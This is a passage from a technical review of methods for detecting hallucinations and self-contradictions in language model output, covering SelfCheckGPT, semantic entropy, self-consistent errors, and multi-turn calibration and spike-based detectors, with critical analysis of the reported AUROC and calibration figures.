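Suppose gpt-6-sol checks 1,000 responses, of which 27 contain a contradiction, and performs as it did on ContraDoc. It would flag about 19 of the 27, but also 13% of the 973 clean responses, or about 126, so only 13% of the responses it flagged would contain a contradiction. For pplx, which raises fewer false alarms, the share would be about 23%. These shares could be too low, because short responses may be easier to check than 38-sentence documents. But false alarms will outnumber real ones whenever contradictions are rare and the judge is only moderately reliable.

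The 2.74% is uncertain for the same reason. The researchers compared several judge models with human annotators on 2,500 separate responses. Humans agreed with only 53.7% of the contradiction flags from Seed-2.0-Pro, the judge used in the benchmark, and 48.8% of those from another judge, Hy3. However, they agreed with 98.7% of Hy3's flags for a more visible fault, notes from the reasoning process left in the final answer. About 30% of the 2,500 responses were cases on which three judges had disagreed, so precision on ordinary responses might be higher.

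The benchmark isn't a sample of ordinary use either, since its questions were chosen because they tend to produce faulty responses. It also counts contradictions inside leaked reasoning notes as leakage, not as contradictions. This could explain why Kimi-K2.5's contradiction rate appeared to rise from 0.37% to 1.09% when it used a separate reasoning stage. Without that stage, 42% of its responses contained leaked notes, and any contradictions in those notes were left out of the rate.

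A contradiction proves that a response contains an error, but a judge can flag one where none exists. A user who sees both passages can usually tell in a few seconds whether they conflict, while a "yes" from the judge alone gives the user almost nothing to check.

### Provoking a contradiction

Most false statements in a response don't contradict anything else in it. In *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2023) therefore had the model write more text to compare them with. They tested four older models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, on encyclopedia-style descriptions of 30 people, places and other subjects.

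In one of their examples, ChatGPT described William T. Freeman, a computer vision researcher, and wrote that he was born on 15 August 1955 in the United States. A small program broke this sentence into a subject ("he"), a relation ("was born") and an object (the details of the birth), then removed the object. The group gave ChatGPT the text before the sentence and asked it to write the next sentence by filling the gap. This time, ChatGPT wrote that he was born in 1960.

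A language model, also ChatGPT in this example, received both sentences, explained whether they contradicted each other, and correctly answered yes to the yes-or-no question. It then rewrote the original sentence without the conflicting information, which left only the claim that Freeman was born in the United States. According to Wikipedia, he was born in 1957, so both dates were wrong.

Removing one fact from the sentence worked better than the alternatives, as it kept the subject the same and left the answer open. Asking ChatGPT to rephrase the whole sentence left too little room for a different date, while if the group only asked it to continue the text, it could write about something else entirely.

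The method produced at least one contradiction that human annotators confirmed for 17.7% of ChatGPT's sentences. The share ranged from 15.7% for GPT-4 to 22.9% for Vicuna-13B, a small open model. These figures don't measure how often sentences in the same response contradict each other. In the earlier example, a user who read the original description would have seen only the 1955 date, not the 1960 one. The method doesn't compare sentences at different positions in a response, so it would miss a conflict between the opening and the conclusion.

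If two passages in a response contradict each other, the response must contain an error. But if the checker prompted the model to write one of the passages separately for comparison, the only error may be in that passage, which the user never saw. Mündler and colleagues report that both sentences were false in 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions, so the original sentence was false in at least that share. The figure doesn't show how often the original was the false sentence in the remaining 36.9%.

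In the simple model from the start of this section, a share of 63.1% corresponds to an accuracy of about 23%. The contradictions apparently cluster on details that ChatGPT didn't know. However, the 63.1% is hard to reconcile with the finding that annotators could neither confirm nor refute 35.2% of the contradictions with online sources. If both percentages refer to the same set, less than 2% of the contradictions can have one true sentence. The group may have counted unverifiable sentences as false, or calculated the 63.1% from a smaller set.

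With ChatGPT as the judge, the F1 score for detecting contradictions was about 80% across the four models' texts. On ChatGPT's own text, 84.2% of its flags were correct and it found 83.2% of the contradictions. Weaker judges missed far more, with Vicuna-13B finding only 25.1% of the contradictions in the same text. These scores measure how well the judges compared sentence pairs, not the share of false statements in the descriptions that the method caught, because many false statements may never have produced a contradiction.

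Mündler and colleagues also went through each description three times, prompting the model for a new sentence at each position and revising the original whenever the two conflicted. They then deleted any sentence that still had a conflict. This removed 89.5% of the contradictions from ChatGPT's descriptions and made the text only slightly less fluent.

The loop removes contradictory details without checking which is true. In another example, ChatGPT wrote that the PlayStation 4 was the eighth generation of PlayStation consoles, and its new sentence correctly called it the fourth. The revised sentence left out both claims and gave only the console's release year, 2013. The loop would have removed the original claim even if it had been correct. The group reports that the number of informative sentences stayed about the same, but it counted a sentence as informative if it didn't lead to a contradiction,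 so a revised sentence could count even after losing its most useful detail.

Giving ChatGPT passages from a search reduced its contradictions. On 1,500 short factual questions, the method flagged contradictions for 18.2% of ChatGPT's answers without the passages and 12.7% with them. About five in six of these flags were correct. The contradictions that remained with the passages often arose when the passages were irrelevant or lacked the answer.

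Detection used 79 times as many tokens as writing the original description, and the full process with revision used 90 times as many. At 2023 prices, this still cost only four or five US cents per description. The number of requests grows in proportion to the number of sentences, but each request includes all the preceding text, so the total text processed grows with the square of the description's length.

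The method is closely related to repeating a whole answer and comparing the versions, and both miss errors that the model repeats. ChatGPT wrote the original descriptions with normal randomness, but the group turned the randomness off for the replacement sentences, so each was close to the model's most likely answer. If that answer is false and the original description already contains it, the two sentences agree and the method doesn't detect the error.

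## Comparing several answers to the same question

Asking a model the same question several times gives it more chances to contradict itself than a single response does. Methods that compare these answers rest on the assumption that they will agree if the model has learned the relevant fact and vary if it is guessing. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates this with two sentence openings. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model gives most of the probability to "footballer", because Messi probably appears many times in its training data. After "John Smith is a", it may spread the probability over many professions, so each new sample can name a different one.

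The assumption fails when a model alternates between several correct answers or gives the same false answer every time.

### SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy

SelfCheckGPT checks a response sentence by sentence against other responses to the same prompt. Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write Wikipedia-style passages on 238 subjects, mostly people, and then generated 20 more passages on each with a higher temperature, which makes the wording more random. They tried five ways to compare them. In the simplest to follow, a language model judges whether each of the N extra passages supports the sentence. A "yes" counts as 0, a "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average:

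score = (1/N) · Σ xₙ

If 14 of 20 passages support the claim that the footbridge opened in 1911 and six don't, the score is 0.3. Another version replaces the language model with an entailment model and averages the probability of a contradiction.

These versions treat rare details differently. Suppose one passage mentions that the bridge's engineer collected stamps, and none of the others do. The first version gives this sentence the worst possible score even if it is true, because no other passage supports it. The entailment version ignores the probability of "neither" and rescales the probabilities of agreement and contradiction, so the score depends on which of those two the model rates as slightly more likely.

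Human annotators found at least some false information in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. Manakul and colleagues report that SelfCheckGPT detected these sentences better than GPT-3's own token probabilities did. But flagging every sentence would have been right 73% of the time, so this test would overstate the method's precision on a model that makes fewer errors.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy, which takes three steps to compute. The model generates several answers, an entailment model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, and a program computes the entropy of the groups. When only the text is available, the probability pₖ of a meaning is the share of answers in its group:

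H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Suppose a model answers ten times, and six answers give 1911, three give 1914 and one gives 1908. Then

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

The entropy is in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. With base-2 logarithms, it would be 1.30 bits. The maximum for ten answers is ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, when all of them differ. If all ten are identical, the entropy is 0, even if they are all wrong.

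Unlike sampling agreement, entropy depends on how the minority answers are distributed. If six answers give 1911 and the other four each give a different year, the agreement on 1911 is still 0.6, but the entropy rises to 1.23. But entropy is calculated over all the answers, so it is the same whichever one the user received. In the first example, it is 0.90 for both 1911 and 1908, although the agreement is 0.6 for 1911 and 0.1 for 1908.

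The grouping can also go wrong. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others just 1998. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the method put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer.

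Farquhar and colleagues limit their claims to confabulations, their term for false answers that change for irrelevant reasons, such as the random numbers used in sampling. For example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, G12D. They state that their method doesn't help with errors that a model makes consistently because of bad training data or faulty reasoning.

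"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on four sets of factual questions and one of maths problems, with ten samples per question. Entropy computed after grouping the answers by meaning detected wrong answers better than the alternatives of the time. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed over exact wording and 0.698 for P(True), which uses the model's own verdict on its answer.

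### Results in 2026

Several 2026 studies report much lower scores for the same methods. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using two Llama 3 models and two Qwen3 models. Every sampling method used the same five samples for each question, which makes the comparison unusually fair. The table gives the average AUROC over eight question-answering datasets, including trivia, multiple-choice questions and questions about a passage.

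| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.685 | 0.630 | 0.619 | 0.644 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| SelfCheckGPT with an entailment model | 0.737 | 0.698 | 0.626 | 0.629 |
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| P(True) | 0.716 | 0.685 | 0.769 | 0.739 |
| Best detector using hidden states | 0.820 | 0.784 | 0.809 | 0.783 |

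Perplexity is the inverse of the length-normalised token probability and needs only one answer. It still scored higher than every sampling method on these datasets for all four models, though the margin was tiny for Llama 3.2 3B. Hidden states are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The best detectors that used hidden states had to be trained on other answers, and most needed those answers to be labelled right or wrong. These detectors can't be used on a chatbot that returns only text.

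Semantic entropy also scored below SelfCheckGPT for all four models, although both used the same samples. One likely reason is that SelfCheckGPT scores the answer the user received, while semantic entropy scores the question. On maths problems, semantic entropy was close to guessing for both Llama models, at 0.51 and 0.52. Two correct solutions that take different steps may not imply each other, so the method could put nearly every solution in its own group, whether right or wrong.

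Sampling was more useful on some other tasks. On questions that require applying a theorem, a version of SelfCheckGPT scored 0.741 with Llama 3.2 3B, while perplexity scored 0.513.

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested four small models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, on 50 questions from each of three datasets. Asking the model to rate its own claims gave an AUROC of 0.688 over all 600 responses, and measuring agreement among five samples gave 0.638. Semantic entropy was slightly worse than guessing, because the models' answers varied more when they were right than when they were wrong. Cherif suggests that wrong answers converged on common misconceptions, while right answers took different forms. Cherif then reverses the score and reports the improved result, but a user who applied semantic entropy as intended would have trusted the wrong answers more.

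HalluScan is too small to support firm conclusions. Its best result, an AUROC of 0.915 for sampling agreement, comes from one model's answers to 50 questions on a dataset where about 93% of all answers were wrong. If that model's error rate was typical, the AUROC comes from comparing only three or four right answers with the wrong ones.

In *BEACON*, Bera, Ali and colleagues (2026) report even lower scores for the original methods: 0.595 for semantic entropy and 0.579 for a SelfCheckGPT-style measure. Their detector combines 31 measurements, including both kinds of entropy and the similarity between a model's direct answer and its step-by-step answer. Its AUROC averaged 0.812 over five runs, with a best of 0.825.

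### Why the scores are so far apart

The comparison in *BEACON* favours the new detector. Bera and colleagues trained it on labelled examples from the same datasets as the test questions, whereas semantic entropy and the SelfCheckGPT score received no training. They also pooled seven datasets with very different error rates, from 27% on BoolQ, which has yes/no questions, to 85% on MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps. A score that knew only which dataset a question came from would reach an AUROC of about 0.78 on the pooled questions, without looking at any answers. (This calculation uses the published size of each dataset. The sizes add up to 6,017 questions, although the stated total is 7,617.)

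The detector could have learned to tell the datasets apart, even though its measurements don't include the dataset's name. Bera and colleagues rescaled the measurements separately for each dataset, so the same original value, such as an entropy of zero, became a different number in each one. When they trained and tested the detector within one dataset at a time, its AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.75 and averaged 0.63. The smaller training sets may explain part of this drop, but most of the apparent advantage over semantic entropy could still come from identifying which questions are hard.

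The labels may have lowered all the scores. *BEACON* labels an answer correct if its numerical similarity to a reference answer is at least 0.85, a method that Bera and colleagues acknowledge is noisy. A correct full-sentence answer could fall below that threshold when the reference is a single word. One entropy measure had an AUROC of 0.28, so reversing it would give 0.72, better than any untrained score in the comparison. That is hard to explain unless the labels or the mix of datasets distorted the results.

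Tests on short factual questions with seven- or eight-billion-parameter models give scores closer to the original ones. Li, Dai and Li (2026) tested semantic entropy on three such models in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* and found AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.78 on trivia and 0.66 to 0.72 on two other datasets. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) grouped ten sampled answers by meaning and measured their agreement with the model's main answer. This method scored 0.874 for Llama 3.1 8B on PopQA, a set of short questions about people and things, many of them obscure. In *OpenHalDet*, semantic entropy scored 0.625 for the same model on a much broader mix of questions.

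The type of question therefore seems to matter at least as much as the method. Comparing repeated answers works best when the answer is short, has one correct meaning and has many plausible alternatives. With a yes/no question, two independent guesses will often agree by chance.

### Errors that the model repeats

The most serious objection to these methods is that a model can repeat a falsehood as reliably as a fact. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call these repeated falsehoods self-consistent errors. They took a model's most likely answer to a question and generated 15 more with moderate randomness. They classed an error as self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning, and as inconsistent otherwise.

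The study tested nine Llama and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a greater share of the errors in larger models. For example, if a small model gets 50 of 100 questions wrong and gives the same wrong answer every time on ten of them, while a large model gets 20 wrong and also repeats ten, a check for varying answers can find at most 40 of the small model's 50 errors and at most 10 of the large model's 20.

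A model can meet the threshold of 15 matching samples and still sometimes give a different answer. If it gives one answer 95% of the time, all 15 samples will match that answer in 46% of tests (0.95¹⁵). Some self-consistent errors would therefore become inconsistent with more samples or a higher temperature, although a higher temperature would also make correct answers vary.

Tan, Sun and colleagues then tested four kinds of detector on each type of error. One was a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from a model's hidden states whether an answer is right. They trained it either on the dataset used for the test or on the other one. The table gives the average AUROC, calculated from the published scores, over both datasets and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

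| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Same probe plus a second model | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Same probe plus a second model | 0.83 | 0.92 |

Semantic entropy was the best of the three untrained methods on inconsistent errors and the worst on self-consistent ones, where its AUROC ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Its low scores follow almost inevitably from how self-consistent errors are defined. If these errors all have zero entropy, they can only tie with right answers that never vary, and must look safer than right answers that do. The results for the other detectors are more informative, because the researchers didn't use those detectors' scores to sort the errors.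 On self-consistent errors, token probabilities were little better than guessing, and even the probes did noticeably worse than on inconsistent ones.

These figures also help to explain the range of scores for semantic entropy. AUROC is an average over pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so with the same right answers throughout, the two types of error combine in proportion:

AUROC = s · A₁ + (1 − s) · A₂

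Here, s is the share of wrong answers that are self-consistent, and A₁ and A₂ are the AUROCs for self-consistent and inconsistent errors. With the table's averages of A₁ = 0.46 and A₂ = 0.88, the overall AUROC is 0.83 if 12% of errors are self-consistent and 0.67 if half are.

The 12% figure comes from Li, Dai and Li, who found that Llama 3 8B gave identical output in all ten runs for about that share of its wrong answers on SQuAD, a reading dataset. The true share of self-consistent errors could be higher, since the same error can be worded differently from run to run. But two thirds of the errors would have to be self-consistent to bring the AUROC down to about 0.60, the value *OpenHalDet* reports for Qwen3. Repeated errors probably explain such low scores only in part, and the wider range of tasks likely explains much of the rest.

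### Checking with a second model

Different models often repeat different errors. On questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. The larger model probably answers more of the questions correctly, which would explain some of the low overlap.

Tan, Sun and colleagues used this to improve their probe. They gave the question and the first model's answer to a second model, trained another probe on the second model's hidden states, and combined the two scores:

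score = (1 − λ) · score from the first model + λ · score from the second

They chose the weight λ on separate validation data. Adding the second model raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86 when the training and test data matched, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when they didn't (see table). In both cases, the gain made up slightly more than half of the original probe's shortfall on these errors.

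The benefit comes partly from using a better model. Qwen2.5 7B's own probe scored 0.825 on self-consistent errors in the model's answers to science questions. When Qwen2.5 72B was the second model, the best weight was λ = 1, so the combined score used only the larger model and reached 0.869. A second model with three billion parameters still helped, but by only one to two points.

The second model needs to process the answer only once, so this method takes much less computation than sampling, but it requires labelled training data and access to both models' internals. Other groups compare the text of answers sampled from two models. This would also work for closed chatbots, but Tan, Sun and colleagues estimate that it takes 10 to 20 extra generations per question. And if both models learned the same misconception, they will agree on it.

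Li, Dai and Li tried to make a model's answers vary more when they are wrong. They trained it on several wordings of each correct answer, all with the same meaning. Afterwards, its wrong answers varied more in meaning, while its right ones mostly varied in wording. For Qwen2.5 7B on trivia, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.732 to 0.839. Ordinary training on single answers raised it to 0.803, so the extra variety accounts for about a third of the gain.

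### The same history or a fresh conversation

Most of these tests use questions with no conversation before them. In a long conversation, the checker has to decide what to include in the prompt when asking the model again, and this choice can completely change the result.

Suppose that, in a fresh conversation, a model gives the footbridge's opening as 1911 in 40% of its answers, 1914 in 35% and 1908 in 25%. The semantic entropy is about 1.08 nats, which is a strong warning. If the conversation already contains a message from the model giving the date as 1911, 95% of new answers might repeat that date, and the entropy would fall to about 0.20. The new answers agree because they all follow the same earlier message, so their agreement doesn't make 1911 more likely to be true.

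Experiments covered earlier suggest that this effect is large. Kumaran and colleagues' model kept its first answer far more often when that answer was visible, and in the snowballing tests GPT-4 rejected most of its false claims in a new session. Chakrabarti's finding that semantic entropy was lower for errors that followed another error is also consistent with this effect, though there are other explanations for it.

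False statements earlier in a conversation can't influence answers generated in a fresh one, but the model may then lack information it needs to answer the question. For example, "When did it open?" is unclear without the earlier turns. The user may also have supplied a document, corrected a misunderstanding or specified which of two bridges they meant. Without this context, the answers could vary because the question is ambiguous, or they could agree but describe the wrong bridge.

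The checker can reduce this problem by rewriting the question so that it makes sense on its own, such as "When did the footbridge beside the town's railway station open?" The rewritten question should keep the user's details and leave out the model's claims. Calling it "the coronation footbridge" would carry over the model's unsupported story about George V and bias the new answers towards 1911.

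Another option is to keep the user's messages and delete the model's replies. This takes little effort and preserves the user's documents and corrections. However, users often repeat what a model has told them, and a message such as "Who designed it, if it opened in 1911?" would reintroduce the model's claim about the date.

Sampling answers both within the conversation and in fresh ones gives more information than either method alone. If the answers agree within the conversation but vary outside it, the model may be repeating a guess. If they agree on 1911 inside and on 1914 outside, either the history contains a relevant fact or the model is sticking to an early mistake, and reading the earlier turns should show which. If all the answers agree in both settings, they could still be wrong, because a fresh conversation removes the influence of the history but not a misconception from training.

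Longer replies are also hard to compare. Farquhar and colleagues considered checking GPT-4's biographies by regenerating each sentence from the text before it. But the new sentence might describe the person's family when the original described their profession, so the two could differ without contradicting each other. Instead, they extracted 150 claims from biographies of 21 people, had a language model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. Mündler and colleagues solve the same problem by fixing the subject before refilling a sentence.

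The AUROCs above mostly measure how well comparing repeated answers works outside a conversation. *OpenHalDet* includes CoQA, a set of questions with dialogue context, but its main results average CoQA with seven other sets. The method could perform much worse than these scores suggest if the checker samples from a history that already contains the model's answer.

### Cheaper substitutes

Ten extra answers and the comparisons between them cost far more than the original answer. Gabriel and Wang therefore tested whether the first token of a short answer already reveals the uncertainty. For a question such as "Who wrote Hamlet?", the first token usually commits the model to a name. They took the 100 most likely tokens at that position, rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1, computed the entropy H and defined

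φ = 1 − H / ln 100

The score φ is 1 if all the probability is on one token and 0 if it is spread evenly over the hundred tokens. It isn't the chance that the answer is right. If the probability is split evenly between two tokens, H is 0.69 and φ is still 0.85, so only the ranking of scores is meaningful.

The comparison covered three open models with seven or eight billion parameters and 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, TriviaQA and PopQA. First-token confidence had an average AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.793 for agreement by meaning among ten samples and 0.700 for stated confidence. Its advantage over agreement was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and dataset, so it is better to call the two roughly equal. However, first-token confidence needs only one generation, compared with eleven for agreement. Adding the agreement score to first-token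 confidence raised the AUROC by just 0.021 on average.

Gabriel and Wang state that the method may not work for long answers, larger models or questions with retrieved documents. It needs token probabilities, which many chatbots don't provide, and it won't catch a falsehood to which the model assigns a high probability. Earlier statements in the conversation would also influence its result, just as they influence repeated answers. If a reply opens with "The footbridge opened in", its first token carries no information about the date.

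Joo, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, detect hallucinations by comparing a model's answer with one extra answer, using only the text. They had GPT-3 answer each question normally, then again with the answer beginning "I am not sure but it could be". On two sets of about 1,000 questions, 88% and 90% of the right answers stayed the same, but only 45% and 43% of the wrong ones did. If a changed answer is treated as a sign that the original was wrong, these rates correspond to AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.74.

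Starting the second answer with "It must be" separated right from wrong answers slightly better than starting it with an expression of doubt on both datasets, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.74, so the method doesn't seem to depend on doubt. A new opening may just be another way to make a guess vary. GPT-3 is far behind current models, and if newer models repeat a larger share of their errors, the method will probably miss more of them.

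## Using changes across turns to predict errors

Token probabilities and repeated answers measure a model's uncertainty at one point in a conversation. A detector could take these measurements at every turn and look for a steady fall in confidence or a sudden reversal. The extra measurements are worth taking only if they separate right answers from wrong ones better than a single measurement does.

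### Calibration at each turn

In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, a paper at the July 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model that is well calibrated at the start of a conversation stays that way. They compute the expected calibration error for one turn at a time:

ECE@T = Σₖ (n_Tk / n_T) · |accuracy_Tk − confidence_Tk|

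Here, n_T is the number of replies at turn T and n_Tk is the number of those in confidence bin k. As with InfoECE, errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an ECE pooled over all turns. Suppose a model gives the same number of answers at each of two turns, always with 70% confidence. If it is right 90% of the time at the first turn and 50% at the second, the pooled ECE is zero.

In the persuasion test, a model answered a question in a few words and then received one of eight messages at random. They ranged from "Are you certain about that?" to "That is a stupid response! Think before you answer." None contained evidence, and only one proposed a different answer. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the ECE based on token probabilities rose from 6.43 points to 26.41 after a single message. The reported result for this test is the best of five runs, so a typical run may have been worse.

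On the same dataset, the other confidence measures deteriorated too. The last two rows of the table are for trained networks, described below.

| Confidence measure | Llama 3.1 8B, turn 1 → 2 | Qwen2.5 7B, turn 1 → 2 | Gemma 2 9B, turn 1 → 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 6.4 → 26.4 | 24.1 → 33.4 | 10.2 → 15.5 |
| Sampling agreement | 19.8 → 28.1 | 15.0 → 25.5 | 30.7 → 36.2 |
| Stated confidence | 22.0 → 41.7 | 43.6 → 58.2 | 26.4 → 30.9 |
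| P(True) | 22.9 → 32.5 | 31.4 → 38.3 | 25.7 → 27.4 |
| Network trained on all turns together | 6.6 → 21.3 | 8.0 → 14.5 | 14.7 → 16.4 |
| Network trained turn by turn | 5.0 → 2.3 | 7.7 → 3.1 | 8.3 → 9.2 |

Llama became overconfident, while Kumaran and colleagues found that objections lower confidence too far. Both findings can hold because Kumaran and colleagues tracked confidence in the model's first answer, while Zhang and colleagues score confidence in its current answer. If a model switches its answer from 1911 to 1914, its confidence in 1911 can fall sharply while its confidence in 1914 is high.

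Among the conversations in which confidence rose, 23.7% on average went from a right answer to a wrong one. In those conversations, the two confidence readings are for different answers, so they don't show growing confidence in one claim. The figure also needs to be compared with the rate among conversations in which confidence fell. If the same share of those went from right to wrong, a user couldn't predict this error from the direction of the change. Still, the result shows that confidence can rise after an objection even when the new answer is wrong.

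Much of the added calibration error disappears when the evaluator scores each reply without the earlier turns. In one comparison, the group paired each reply with only the original question and recomputed its token probability, which required no training. Llama's ECE then stayed between 7.0 and 9.4 points for all five turns, apparently on TriviaQA again, so most of the added error was gone. Qwen's score was poor from the start, and its ECE stayed between 20 and 25 points even with this method.

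### A network trained on each turn

The group's own remedy, MTCal, does use the conversation. A small two-layer network reads the model's hidden states, averaged over the input tokens, and outputs a confidence. Training can't minimise the ECE directly, because sorting answers into bins involves abrupt jumps. Instead, the group sorts the training replies at each turn into bins by token probability and calculates the accuracy in each bin. The network then learns to output that accuracy for every reply in the bin. If 100 replies at the second turn have token probabilities between 0.8 and 0.9, and 55 of them are right, the target for all 100 is 0.55. Training minimises

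L = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ (Aᵢₜ − cᵢₜ)²

where N is the number of conversations, Tᵢ is the number of turns in conversation i, Aᵢₜ is the accuracy of the bin that contains its reply at turn t, and cᵢₜ is the network's confidence in that reply.

For Llama on TriviaQA, the network that handled each turn separately had an ECE of 5.04 points at the first turn and 2.31 at the second. The same kind of network, trained with bins that pooled all the turns, had an ECE of 21.29 points at the second turn.

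This training doesn't reward the network for ranking right answers above wrong ones, since the 55 right replies and the 45 wrong ones in the example above have the same target. The paper doesn't report AUROC, but it does report the Brier score, which reflects both ranking and calibration. This score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Over all turns, Llama's Brier score on TriviaQA fell from 22.2 with token probabilities to 20.0 with the network. Giving every answer 50% confidence would score 25, so the improvement is much smaller than the ECE suggests.

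It's also unclear how much MTCal gains from the earlier turns. Averaged over five turns, it had a lower ECE than Apricot, an existing method that read only the original question and the latest reply. The ECE was 4.9 points for MTCal and 6.4 for Apricot with Llama, 4.9 and 11.1 with Qwen, and 5.3 and 9.4 with Gemma. But Apricot reads only text, while MTCal has access to hidden states, and MTCal was already ahead at the first turn, when it had no history to use. Training MTCal with and without the earlier turns would show how much they contribute.

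The task may have been easier because each conversation stopped when the model changed its answer or after five turns, so every later reply either kept the original answer or changed it. Far more of the changes turned a right answer into a wrong one than the reverse. In one published example, the network's confidence in Henry IV as the first Lancastrian king rose from 0.65 to 0.75 over three turns, then fell to 0.44 when the model switched to Henry of Grosmont, which a user could have noticed without the network.

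### Letting confidence choose the words

Zhang and colleagues also used the network to change what the model writes. Their method, ConfChat, takes the five most likely next tokens and gives each one the score

s = λp + (1 − λ)c

where p is the token's probability, c is the network's confidence in it, and λ is 0.4. After the first turn, ConfChat scores candidates both with the first question alone and with the current conversation. A token that is a candidate in both cases gets the sum of its two scores.

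In an invented example that treats each year as a single token, 1911 scores 0.66 and 1914 scores 0.35 with the question alone. After the user insists on 1914, the scores in the conversation are 0.47 for 1911 and 0.52 for 1914. The conversation scores alone would favour 1914, but adding the two sets of scores gives 1.13 for 1911 and 0.87 for 1914, so the model keeps 1911.

ConfChat raised first-turn accuracy by an average of 1.3% and kept accuracy fairly steady through the persuasive messages. But those messages never contained evidence, so favouring the first answer was unlikely to do much harm. If a user correctly gave a date the model had not considered, that date would have only one score, while the original answer could have the sum of two. ConfChat might therefore block good corrections, a problem that Ma and colleagues found when they trained models to resist pressure.

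After training on TriviaQA, the network stayed nearly as well calibrated on science questions and on another set of factual questions. But these tests used the same eight kinds of message, so they can't show whether the network would work with neutral follow-ups, long arguments or true corrections. The network also needs access to hidden states and gives only one score per reply, which is of limited use when a reply contains ten claims.

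### Spikes in a follow-up conversation

A detector can also extend a conversation with its own follow-up prompts. In *Beyond In-Domain Detection* (ICLR 2026), Deng, Fang and colleagues expected models to waver more when a conversation continues from a false answer. They extended each answer into a 20-turn dialogue with scripted follow-ups, which started with mild prompts such as "Great! Continue." and became more demanding. At every turn, an existing classifier called SAPLMA used the model's hidden states to estimate the probability that the reply was a hallucination.

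Their measure, SpikeScore, is the sharpest bend in the resulting series of scores s₁, s₂ and so on:

SpikeScore = maxₖ |sₖ₊₁ − 2sₖ + sₖ₋₁|

If three successive scores are 0.3, 0.9 and 0.3, the value is |0.3 − 1.8 + 0.3| = 1.2. If they are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the value is zero, so a steady rise or fall doesn't count. SpikeScore doesn't compare the model's statements, but the spikes the group inspected coincided with reversals. In one case, the question was how many cookies each of two guests gets if they share 14 equally. The model answered 5, corrected itself to 7 and then went back to 5.

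The table gives the average AUROC over six datasets. The detectors that need training were trained on one dataset, and the group reports testing them on the other five.

| Detector | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, one reading | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Perplexity, largest spike | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
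| SAPLMA, one reading | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| SAPLMA, largest spike | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| ICR Probe, one answer | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Using the largest spike across the follow-up dialogue instead of a single reading of the same score raised the AUROC by 0.06 to 0.08 for perplexity and by about 0.2 for SAPLMA. This is the most direct evidence that a series of readings can beat a single one. However, ICR Probe, which follows how hidden states change between a model's layers, did about as well on two of the four models using only the original answer. A single SAPLMA reading also approached SpikeScore's performance when it had enough training examples and the test questions came from the same dataset. The follow-up dialogue therefore seems most useful when a detector has to work on unfamiliar subjects.

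The published breakdown by dataset is inconsistent, though. Perplexity needs no training, so leaving out one dataset should change its average only by removing that dataset's score. For Llama 3.2 3B, the spike version scores 0.81 in the column that supposedly leaves out CoQA but at most 0.70 in the others, which would require an AUROC of about 0.03 on CoQA. The columns may instead show the dataset used for testing. That wouldn't change the perplexity averages, but it leaves some doubt about which SAPLMA results come from datasets it wasn't trained on.

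Other tests in the paper gave clearer results. Deng and colleagues report that SpikeScore, trained on CoQA and tested on competition maths, reached AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.80 across the four models. With the same training, it reached 0.76 to 0.87 on questions the models answered using retrieved passages, compared with 0.74 to 0.78 for ICR Probe. Telling the models never to contradict the user changed the AUROC by less than 0.02, partly because they stopped following the instruction after four or five turns.

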